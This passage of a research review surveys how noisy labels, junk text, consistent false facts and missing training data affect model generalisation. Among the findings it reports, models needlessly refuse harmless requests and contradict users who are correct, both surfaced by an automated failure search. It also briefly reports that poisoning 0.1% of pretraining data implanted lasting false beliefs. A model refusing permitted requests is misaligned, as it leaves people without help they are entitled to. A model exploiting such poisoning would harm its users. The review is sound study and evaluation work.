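On the familiar tasks, the networks pre-trained with 5% or 10% noise did better than those pre-trained without added noise, and accuracy fell only at higher noise levels. On the shifted tasks, accuracy fell at 5% noise and kept falling as noise increased. Even within a single task, when the final layer was trained on one style of picture, the network pre-trained with 5% noise did better than the one without added noise on new pictures in that style but worse on other styles.

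These results are good evidence that flawed data cause failures on unfamiliar inputs and that ordinary tests miss them. Someone who tested the networks only on a familiar task would have picked one trained on noisy data. The damage is visible in the ImageNet scores in the table, but people who download a trained network rarely have a version trained on cleaner data to compare it with.

Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in the features, the list of numbers into which a network converts each picture. They put the lists for a whole dataset into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. These measure how strongly the features are spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If sᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to σᵢ, the two quantities of interest are

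entropy = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ  and  weakness of the main direction = −log s₁

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.64 and a weakness of 0.22, while the flatter set of 6, 2 and 2 gives 0.95 and 0.51. Adding noise pushed the networks towards the flatter pattern. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly flatter pattern helps on familiar tasks because it gives the final layer more directions to use, but that a weaker main direction makes the features less useful for shifted tasks.

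The evidence for this account is mostly correlational, though the researchers also tested it by adding a small trainable module that pushes both quantities towards better values. With the module, the network pre-trained without added noise became the best on familiar tasks too, and its lead on shifted tasks over the network pre-trained with 5% noise shrank. But the module also improved networks that had no added noise, so it may do something more general than undo the damage from noise.

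### Whether the asymmetry holds up

In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024), the same group repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They added ViT-B/16, which has a different architecture, and trained it on up to 27 million captioned pictures. Again, slight noise helped on familiar tasks, while any noise hurt on shifted ones. ViT-B/16 was also more sensitive than ResNet-50 to noise in its own training task. With 30% wrong labels, its ImageNet accuracy fell 10.6 points, from 78.7% to 68.1%, while ResNet-50's fell 6.9 points.

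The asymmetry became weaker when users retrained more of the network. When the whole network was retrained on the new task, Chen and colleagues no longer found prominent differences between ResNet-50 models first trained on noisy and clean data, although a significant gap remained for ViT-B/16. The benefit of slight noise can also be very small. On a standard test of locating objects in pictures, one detector built on ResNet-50 scored 38.5 with no added noise and 38.6 with 5% or 10%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. With 30% noise, it scored 37.9.

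They also restricted the wrong labels to ImageNet categories related to a particular set of later tasks. Accuracy on those tasks began to fall at a lower noise level than accuracy on unrelated ones, and accuracy on shifted tasks fell at every noise level. The errors were still random but were concentrated in one part of the data. In such cases, the average error rate for the whole dataset would understate the harm to tasks related to that part.

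This is a useful extension by the original researchers, but it isn't an independent replication. The closest test on language models came out differently.

### Gibberish in a language model's diet

Text scraped from the web contains gibberish from decoding errors and abandoned websites. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, imitated this by adding random tokens to eight billion tokens of web text, with random tokens making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the mixture. They trained models with the size and design of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The models' average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20%. If the loss had started at 3.0, a 1% rise would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 3%. Part of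 the rise came from the noisy models having seen less real text by the same point in training, and the gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues allowed for this.

Their explanation starts from the fact that real text almost never begins like gibberish, so a model can in principle learn about one without affecting its predictions for the other. Suppose the model gives the right next token a typical probability of p in clean text and q in gibberish, and that it must give up k units of probability on clean text to gain one on gibberish. If a share α of the data is gibberish, a small trade of this kind lowers the total penalty only when

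α / (kq) > (1 − α) / p

With invented values of p = 0.05, q = 0.00002 and k = 500, the trade lowers the model's average penalty only if more than about 17% of the data is gibberish. A larger k raises that threshold. In the experiment, the model's penalty on the random tokens fell during training, but very slowly.

The results on other text don't fit the asymmetry in the image experiments. The models trained with random tokens predicted scientific preprints and Wikipedia articles slightly better than the clean model did. When Ru and colleagues added a final layer for four text classification tasks, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.3% for the models trained with 1%, 5% and 20% random tokens. They warn that noise can harm later tasks, but their example uses a different kind of noise, with most tokens drawn from about 2,000 of the vocabulary's 50,000 entries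 instead of from all of them. Accuracy then fell to 69.8% with a simple final layer, but with a slightly more complex one it was 71.1%, compared with 71.0% for the clean model.

The two groups' results most likely differ because they added different kinds of noise. A photograph of a dog labelled "teapot" conflicts with the correctly labelled photographs of dogs, and the network has to fit both, whereas a page of random tokens doesn't conflict with the rest of the training data. Preprints and Wikipedia may also be too similar to ordinary web text to count as a severe shift. The results therefore don't show that random noise always makes models worse on unfamiliar inputs, or that it's harmless to language models.

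### Junk that a model can learn

Junk text does more damage when it resembles facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) by training models on a mixture of one-eighth useful facts and seven-eighths junk. Each useful fact appeared 100 times, as in the comparison without junk, so training took eight times as long. When the junk resembled random facts, the models still stored significantly less of the useful material. Training for much longer reduced this shortfall.

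A model can learn little from gibberish, but it can memorise a made-up fact as easily as a true one, and that fact takes up room in the network. The junk here did not contradict the useful facts, so it did harm by creating coverage gaps, where the model failed to learn facts that were in the corpus. *Physics of Language Models* also finds that models can learn which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritise them, so junk from recognisable sources should do less harm.

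Ordinary social media posts can also damage a model that has already been trained. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pre-training of four language models on posts from Twitter/X, then briefly trained each model to follow instructions. They defined junk posts in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts were short and very popular, while the comparison posts were long and had no likes, replies or shares. For the quality definition, another language model sorted posts into junk and high-quality text, and its labels matched human judgments 76% of the time. The table shows how one of the four models, Llama 3 8B, scored on school science questions and on finding information in long texts.

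| Share of junk | Science: engagement | Long texts: engagement | Science: quality | Long texts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

For short, popular posts, scores generally fell as the share of junk rose. For low-quality posts, nearly all the damage occurred at 100% junk and disappeared when a fifth of the posts were replaced with better ones. The bottom two rows show that training on the long, unpopular posts alone lowered the model's score on science questions by five points, so some of the decline came from continued training on tweets of any kind.

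These posts are hardly noise in the usual sense, since a joke isn't an error, but short posts have a consistent pattern that a model can learn. In 84% of its wrong answers on the science questions, the junk-trained model answered without reasoning first. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, however. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the junk-trained model scored 16.6 points below its comparison model on science, compared with 10.0 points below when they selected by length alone. They did not establish why popularity matters so much.

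The study's most striking results are also its least consistent. As the share of low-quality posts fell from 100% to zero, the model's psychopathy score on a personality test went from 46 to 9, then to 24, 27 and 26. The effects on reasoning and long texts deserve more confidence, but they still need an independent replication. The closest work to a replication so far, *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026), reuses the brain-rot setup to test methods of selecting good training examples from a pool that is 90% junk. Its best method selected examples that were 87.6% good text, and the model trained on them was much better at predicting good text. This shows that filtering helps, but it doesn't test whether the original decline would recur in other models or with posts from other platforms.

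### The same error, repeated

None of these experiments isolates the effect of systematic noise, because none compares consistent errors with the same amount of random ones. Krestnikov made this comparison by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of a given type.

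Krestnikov then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to the correct solution and every wrong solution that could have appeared. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its data would score 50% in both cases.

| Errors in half the solutions | Share for the correct solution, 86 million parameters | Problems solved with greedy decoding, same size | Share for the correct solution, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
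|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 52.8% | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One false rule | 48.8% | 35.5% | 49.3% to 50.7% |

The models had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, but none over solutions that followed the false rule. The latter were slightly shorter, which accounts for most of the shortfall from 50% at the smaller size. The gap in problems solved is wider partly because random errors divide the probability given to wrong answers. If a model can't predict which of a dozen wrong answers will appear, it spreads its probability over all of them, so the correct answer can be the most likely one with well under half of the total.

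The preference for correct solutions did not shrink as random errors became more common. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90%. The pattern for consistent errors also appeared in ordinary prose. Models trained on equal parts real Wikipedia paragraphs and copies with consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", preferred the true version only 46% to 49% of the time.

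This work warrants caution because it is a preprint by a single author, who withdrew three claims from the first version after better measurements contradicted them. One false rule of a different design also failed to match the correct solution, which kept 55.6% of the probability. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule determine how well it competes.

Deliberate attacks on training data alter a much smaller share of it. Xing and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which manipulating 0.1% of the pre-training data implanted false beliefs and other unwanted behaviour, which persisted through post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues as part of the evidence that language models replicate errors in their training data. They add that post-training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

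A tiny amount of false data can do this because its effect on a subject depends on its share of the pages about that subject, not its share of the whole corpus. Suppose that 40 pages in a corpus of ten million correctly describe a rare drug interaction. Sixty more pages that repeat the same false claim about it would make up only 0.0006% of the corpus, but 60% of the pages on that subject. Random errors in a fifth of all pages would leave about 32 of the 40 correct, and the other eight would mostly disagree with one another. The random errors would be more than 30,000 times as common overall, but would do less harm to what the model learns about the interaction.

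This can happen without anyone planting errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which is about datasets compiled from scientific papers, gives the example of software that misreads a unit the same way in every paper where that unit appears. Scientists may also copy a wrong value from one another through a chain of citations. Once wrong values outnumber correct ones locally, no purely statistical method can tell which are correct. Finding the errors requires outside knowledge, such as the laws of physics or a record of where each value came from.

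### Small models and artificial errors

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and it isn't obvious how their results extend to larger models. The larger image network lost more accuracy to wrong labels than ResNet-50 did, but it also had a different architecture. In models trained on Krestnikov's main corpus, a preference for correct solutions over random errors appeared only at 86 million parameters, although his measure is biased against smaller models. The brain-rot study used a larger model, but trained it on only about a million tokens of posts after its original training had finished, so the study reveals little about the effect of mixing the same posts into a corpus of trillions of tokens from the start.

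The injected errors are also more evenly spread than real ones. When researchers switch labels at random, a young gull is as likely to be labelled a teapot as another species of gull. Human volunteers are far more likely to choose the wrong gull, and they make that mistake repeatedly. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* notes that errors in its datasets cluster by paper, period and extraction method. Experiments with evenly spread noise therefore probably understate the harm from real errors at the same average rate. Experiments in which a false rule covers half the solutions to every problem of a type overstate the harm, since few real misconceptions are so common or consistent.

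Results from real datasets suggest that noise hurts performance. Chen and colleagues point out that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, performs only about as well after training on two billion uncurated pairs as after training on 400 million carefully cleaned ones. But the two datasets also differ in content, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of errors.

The "clean" datasets in these experiments also contain some mistakes, so the experiments compare more noise with less. The researchers mainly measured accuracy, prediction penalties and probabilities, which don't directly show whether noise makes a model sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Testing that would require training the same language model on cleaner and noisier versions of one corpus, then asking both models about the two pills in several wordings.

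## Experiments that leave things out of the training data

Some experiments withhold something from the training data rather than adding noise, such as one direction of a relationship, a combination of words or a style of picture. Researchers who control the whole training set know exactly which test inputs are out of distribution. They can also put the missing material back and check whether the failure goes away.

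### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models trained on the fact that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time* often can't say who directed *A Journey Through Time*, as a person who had read that fact could. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained the existing model further on a small, chosen dataset, using short documents about invented celebrities. They invented the celebrities so that the facts could not have occurred in earlier training. Some facts appeared only with the name first and others only with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

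| Order in the training documents | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score of 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description it had only seen after the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so the model had not learned even a weak link from description to name. They also tried including other facts in both orders, enlarging the dataset, rewriting the material as questions and answers, and using models of other sizes and families, but none of these changes helped.

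Yet GPT-4 easily reverses such a statement when it is in the prompt. The model can therefore make the inference, but it doesn't do so with what it learned in training.

The reversal curse is a coverage gap only in a loose sense, because the data contains the fact and lacks only one way of stating it. Adding the reversed sentence would prevent the failure, but a better learner wouldn't need it. Failing to infer the reversed statement is also a fault only where that statement follows from the original, a condition that *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) spells out. For example, "Anna is a nurse" doesn't imply that any given nurse is Anna.

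Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked it to name each parent's child, it succeeded on 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. They call this evidence tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data.

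More text may not help much. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. A fact that appears only two or three times on the internet may well be stated in the same order each time.

### What makes the curse go away

Training an ordinary language model on "A is B" rewards it for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A from B. A different objective can train the model to make both predictions from the same sentence. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

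In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden parts of sentences. On three sets of invented facts, a model designed for this kind of training correctly answered 100%, 60% and 86% of reversed questions, such as "who is B?" after training on "A is B". Accuracy was close to zero with ordinary next-token training. When they repeated the training but never hid the entity that comes first in the sentence, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets. The model could answer "who is B?" with A only if its training had sometimes made it predict A.

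Even with the new objective, the model seems to store a fact and its reverse as two unconnected memories rather than one it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found them about as far apart as the states for some quite different facts. A simple classifier could not reliably identify the step from a fact to its reverse, although a more complicated link could exist.

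Changing the training data can also help models answer reversed questions, even without adding reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented marriages. When trained only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model answered almost no reversed questions correctly, such as who Bob's wife is. Adding statements that carry no information, such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob", raised accuracy to about 50% with the same architecture and objective.

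A small calculation shows why empty statements can matter. Suppose a model scores each possible answer with a table of weights, and leave out the words for the relationship, which the full proof includes:

| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Score for answering "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Score for answering "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The marriage fixes the bottom-left entry, and the identity statements fix the top left and bottom right. The data don't fix the top-right entry, x, which the model needs to answer the question about Bob's wife. In the simple networks that Ma and colleagues analysed, training favours the table with the smallest sum of singular values. That sum is 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so training favours 1. Without the identity statements, only the bottom-left entry has to be 1, and the sum is smallest when x is 0.

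The fix is fragile in practice. Accuracy was close to 100% for single-token names but about 10% for three-token names. The plainer statement "the name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all, and the model often learned a shortcut, copying the name in the question and answering that Bob's wife was Bob. Both versions train the model to predict "Alice", so doing that is evidently not enough by itself.

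*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) uses a model to draw inferences from its prompt and adds them to the fine-tuning data. This improved generalisation on several tests. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) instead attributes the reversal curse to the way these networks represent concepts. It breaks the curse with new model designs, but these rely heavily on knowledge that the researchers built in by hand. Changes to the data, the objective or the architecture can each reduce the failure, so the missing sentence is not its only cause.

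### Familiar words in new combinations

An older series of experiments left combinations out of the training data. In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a dataset that pairs commands such as "jump around right" with the actions that carry them out. They tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks were almost perfect when the researchers split the commands randomly into training and test sets. The networks did very poorly when the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, or used a word they had learned only in isolation.

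In this SCAN experiment, the training set contained "walk", "run" and "look" in all sorts of commands, but "jump" only as a command by itself. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) gives the example of a person who learns that "dax" is a verb and can immediately follow "dax twice and then dax again". The paper also points out that the networks had memorised biases present in the training set. The rule that "jump" never combines with other words fits every training example, and so does the rule that it behaves like "walk". The data therefore don't determine which rule is correct, so *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) seems right to caution that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

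There is some evidence that chance determines which of these rules a network learns. *Jump to better conclusions* cites work by Liska and colleagues in which networks differed only in their starting weights, yet just a small number learned to compose functions.

Changing the architecture helped. *Compositionality decomposed* reports that convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, though their errors followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. A recurrent network that processes syntax and meaning separately also did substantially better than other recurrent networks. But in 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a standard network does generalise systematically if its training episodes are designed for it, so the failures of standard networks may not be due to the architecture alone.

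So the standard design doesn't rule out composition, and the original SCAN training just didn't encourage it. This supports the data explanation, but only in a broad sense, because designing episodes to teach composition is a bigger change than adding the missing command "jump twice". It changes which skill the training rewards, which is close to changing the objective.

### Reasoning that breaks outside its training

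Current language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. This could solve the problem of new combinations, since a model that has learned each step could apply the steps in any order. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on models trained from scratch on strings of letters.

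In one study, the main tasks combine two operations. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A model receives a string and two operations, writes the intermediate string and then gives the answer. In one experiment, the training data contained F1 then F1, F1 then F2, and F2 then F1, but not F2 then F2. When tested on the missing pair, the model wrote the intermediate steps correctly every time but gave the right answer in only 0.01% of cases.

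In another experiment, a model was trained only to apply F1 and then F2. Given HUSP and told to apply F1 twice, it correctly applied F1 once to get UHFC, but then applied F2, as in training, and got HFCU. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so models trained on one order gave correct answers for the opposite order, even though the steps they wrote were wrong. When Zhao and colleagues introduced a third operation for which the order does matter, the models no longer answered correctly.

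Changes of length were just as damaging. A model trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters, and in one example it gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter question. This is another case of underspecification, because the rule "write four letters" fits every training example. Training on a range of text lengths made the model better at handling small changes of length.

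The hardest of these tests require a model to apply F2 when the training data never include it. No learner could work out what F2 means from examples of F1, so these tests don't measure how well a model reasons. The test with three of the four pairs is more informative, because its training data show what each operation does.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with between 62,000 and three billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on two-step problems. Both scored 100% on new two-step problems but almost nothing on problems with one or three steps. Random changes to 5% of the prompt cut their accuracy to 32% and 10%. The small models generally learned an unseen combination quickly when about 15 examples of it were added per 100,000 training examples, but the researchers describe this kind of fine-tuning as a patch that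 doesn't fix the underlying problem. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data.

### Reasoning that survives longer problems

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got much better results on a similar task in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. Their Atom-Task uses strings of six Greek letters and five operations: reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs, double each letter, remove consecutive duplicates, and move the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on one-step problems, three-step problems, or a mixture of three-step and five-step problems. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total, so sets with longer problems had fewer of them. At each step, the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations.

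| Training problems | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test | 9-step test, trained without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 5.7% |

Liang and colleagues also withheld combinations by removing one operation from all the multi-step training problems but keeping it in one-step problems, much as "jump" appeared only alone in SCAN. On nine-step tests, these models scored between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation was withheld. Without a full record of the current state, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

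They explain the success with a theorem. If training covers every kind of step that a long problem needs, then

error on the long problem ≤ C × (sum of the errors on the individual steps)

where the errors are average penalties and C doesn't depend on the number of steps. A model can therefore solve a long problem that it has never seen, provided that each step is familiar and its errors on the steps are small enough.

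But the results in the table suggest that the steps in longer problems are less familiar. The model trained on three-step problems solved 99.3% of new ones. If its chance of an error at each step were constant and independent, it should have solved about 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved only 79%. This is probably because long problems contain longer lists of remaining operations, and perhaps longer strings, than any in training. Liang and colleagues have a version of the theorem for this situation, with an extra term for the difference between training and test steps. Training on a mixture of lengths seems to reduce that difference.

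Both groups agree that performance gets worse as inputs get further from the training data. Neither shows a model carrying out an operation it has never seen. Their results differ for new combinations and new lengths, where Zhao and colleagues found almost complete failure and Liang and colleagues found modest losses.

The variety of the training problems probably explains much of this conflict. With two operations there are only four possible pairs, so a model can fit the data by learning each pair as a unit. Five operations give 125 possible three-step sequences, and it is easier to learn five operations than 125 sequences. Pre-training alone can't explain the difference, since the pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned also failed. It may still have helped, because Qwen3-4B had probably been trained on examples of reversing and doubling, whereas pretrained models initially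 gave random answers on Zhao and colleagues' tasks. Nobody has settled the matter by varying only the number of operations.

### Real arithmetic problems and damaged reasoning

Liang and colleagues tested for the same robustness on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They fine-tuned two models on different selections of 30,000 problems from a related collection, MetaMathQA. They chose one selection at random and the others to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.2% after training on the random selection and between 78.6% and 79.5% after training on the others. Llama2-7B scored 39.1% with the random selection and between 36.6% and 38.7% with the others.

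The shifts made little difference, but they were mild, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections belong to the same family. Qwen2.5-3B also scored 64% before any fine-tuning, so it could already solve many such problems. Filtering the last 30,000 training examples cannot remove what a model learned in pre-training.

The same study tested noise in the reasoning itself. In the Atom-Task, the researchers deleted or scrambled half of the recorded elements in up to 20% of the training steps. After training on damaged three-step problems, the model still solved 91% of seven-step problems, about as many as before. In half of the GSM8K training examples, they deleted one step or changed a number in it. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 39.1% to 37.7% for Llama2-7B.

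The errors were random, so the small losses fit the earlier finding that models tolerate errors with no consistent pattern. Liang and colleagues did not test a consistent false rule. In their Atom-Task results, leaving written steps or longer problems out of the training data hurt performance far more than damaging a fifth of the steps. This suggests that gaps can matter more than random noise for this kind of generalisation.

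### Styles of picture

CLIP, a model that matches images to text, is much more robust than most image classifiers. Robustness here means how much more accurate a network is on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. CLIP differs from earlier networks in its training images, its use of captions and its objective, any of which could explain its advantage.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang and colleagues tested the explanations for CLIP's robustness and ruled out the captions, the objective and the size of the training set. Robustness changed substantially when they switched from captioned ImageNet pictures to another collection, YFCC, and they concluded that the choice of training distribution matters most. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes this as a claim about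 image diversity, but still treats the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

Diverse training data could help in two ways. Varied pictures might teach a network features that work in any style, or the training set might include the styles used in the test. Another sketch isn't out of distribution for a network that has trained on thousands of them. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They built classifiers to sort pictures by style and used them to extract two training sets from LAION-400M, a huge web collection. One contains natural images and the other contains renditions, such as drawings. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images has seen no drawings, except any that the classifiers missed, so drawings test it on a new style.

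The finding by Fang and colleagues supports the data explanation whether diversity works by teaching general features or by including the test styles. In the first case, a varied collection should also help with styles that nobody thought to include. In the second, developers have to anticipate every style that users will send.

### From small models to large ones

The results of the image experiments are the easiest to apply to deployed models, because the experiments used real pictures and a type of model that people use. The reversal curse may well apply more widely too. It appeared in GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and Berglund and colleagues cite separate evidence that it affects pre-training as well as fine-tuning. Its practical importance is harder to estimate, since many popular facts appear in both orders in a large corpus.

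The chain-of-thought experiments call for more caution. The failures that Zhao and colleagues found persisted in larger models, but no commercial model trains only on two-step problems. Their results are good evidence that a model with a gap like this in its training data will fail, but they can't show how many gaps remain in a corpus of trillions of tokens, where a very small share of examples might be enough to fill one. Liang and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning and search from their theory, although developers use both to improve reasoning. Researchers therefore also need to test finished models on new problems.

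Narrow fine-tuning left two broadly pre-trained models brittle or less capable, and this result may carry over to practical use better than the artificial tasks suggest. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, Qwen3-14B could not solve one-step problems, which are easier. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 64% to 19% on GSM8K after Liang and colleagues trained it to give answers without written steps. A developer who adapts a general model to one company's forms could create the same problem, even if the original training data had no relevant gaps.

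## Tracing failures back to the training data

Developers of ordinary chatbots also fine-tune on narrow data. They combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, solving math problems or refusing harmful requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that each of these chunks also contains unintended patterns, such as a typical vocabulary or layout, and that a model can learn to treat these patterns as signals for the behaviour. They traced strange answers by finished models back to the training examples.

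When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The reply contains the right sum, so a missing fact can't explain why the model contradicted the user instead of agreeing. When a prompt described a parent who had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated it as a riddle whose answer was a donkey.

These failures resemble shortcut learning, a term that dates to Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 paper. Most of that paper's examples come from image recognition, where a picture of a cow has a clear correct label. Murray and colleagues point out that post-training is less clear-cut. Post-training examples show that a model should sometimes contradict a user, but they rarely show exactly when it should stop doing so.

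### Searching for misplaced behaviour

To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF. A researcher describes an unwanted behaviour, such as telling users that they are wrong when they are right. The program then picks up to five attributes for a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". One language model writes a prompt that fits the attributes, the model under test answers it, and another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the behaviour.

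The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that have it. An attribute shared by three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 gets a weight of 240, so in the next round the program picks it four times as often as an attribute whose only prompt scored 60. Over several rounds, the search concentrates on the kinds of prompt that make the model fail. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

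The table gives the percentage of the 75 prompts returned by each search that produced the unwanted behaviour.

| Behaviour | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs, such as distress | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
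| Contradicting a correct user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These scores come from a search for failures, so they are not failure rates in ordinary use. With the typical settings, 15 parallel searches each try 360 prompts per round for 5 to 15 rounds, or 27,000 to 81,000 prompts in total, and return the worst ones they find. A score of 100% for refusals means the search filled its list with needless refusals, but Haiku 4.5 may still answer nearly all harmless requests. A low score is also ambiguous. For mathematics, Murray and colleagues suggest that the models may be more reliable or that the search may be worse at finding failures.

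The failures found in the searches were usually repeatable. The researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, except in mathematics.

Murray and colleagues also asked Haiku 4.5 about one sum in many different wordings, 20 times each. It said the sum was false every time when asked "Is 2+5=7?" or "Is this true: 2+5=7?", but never when asked "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Its answers to these four prompts were perfectly consistent across runs but extremely sensitive to wording. They found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error. When they repeated the search with Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message, failures became much rarer but did not disappear.

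### From a response to the examples behind it

Outsiders can't trace Haiku's odd arithmetic to its source without its training data. Murray and colleagues therefore studied Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all its post-training data. A second program, TURF, looks for the training examples that led to a given behaviour in Tülu 3.

To prepare the data, a language model describes each training prompt in ten short phrases and each training response in ten more. Software sorts the phrases about prompts into 25,000 groups by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. The program then traces a faulty response in four steps:

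1. One language model describes the response in ten phrases, and another picks the phrases most responsible for the fault, such as "The response provides extensive code examples".
2. For each of these phrases, the program finds the 1,000 most similar phrases about training responses.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those training responses and counts how often each group of prompt phrases occurs among them.
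4. It compares these counts for the features of the faulty prompt and reports the feature with the highest count as the likely trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code that nobody had asked for, and TURF traced this to formal, elaborate wording in the prompts, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model had apparently learned to associate the word with requests for code.

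The count isn't adjusted for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a very common feature could have a high count by chance. The result is best treated as a suspicion to test. Murray and colleagues tested two other suspicions by changing the style of existing questions but not their content.

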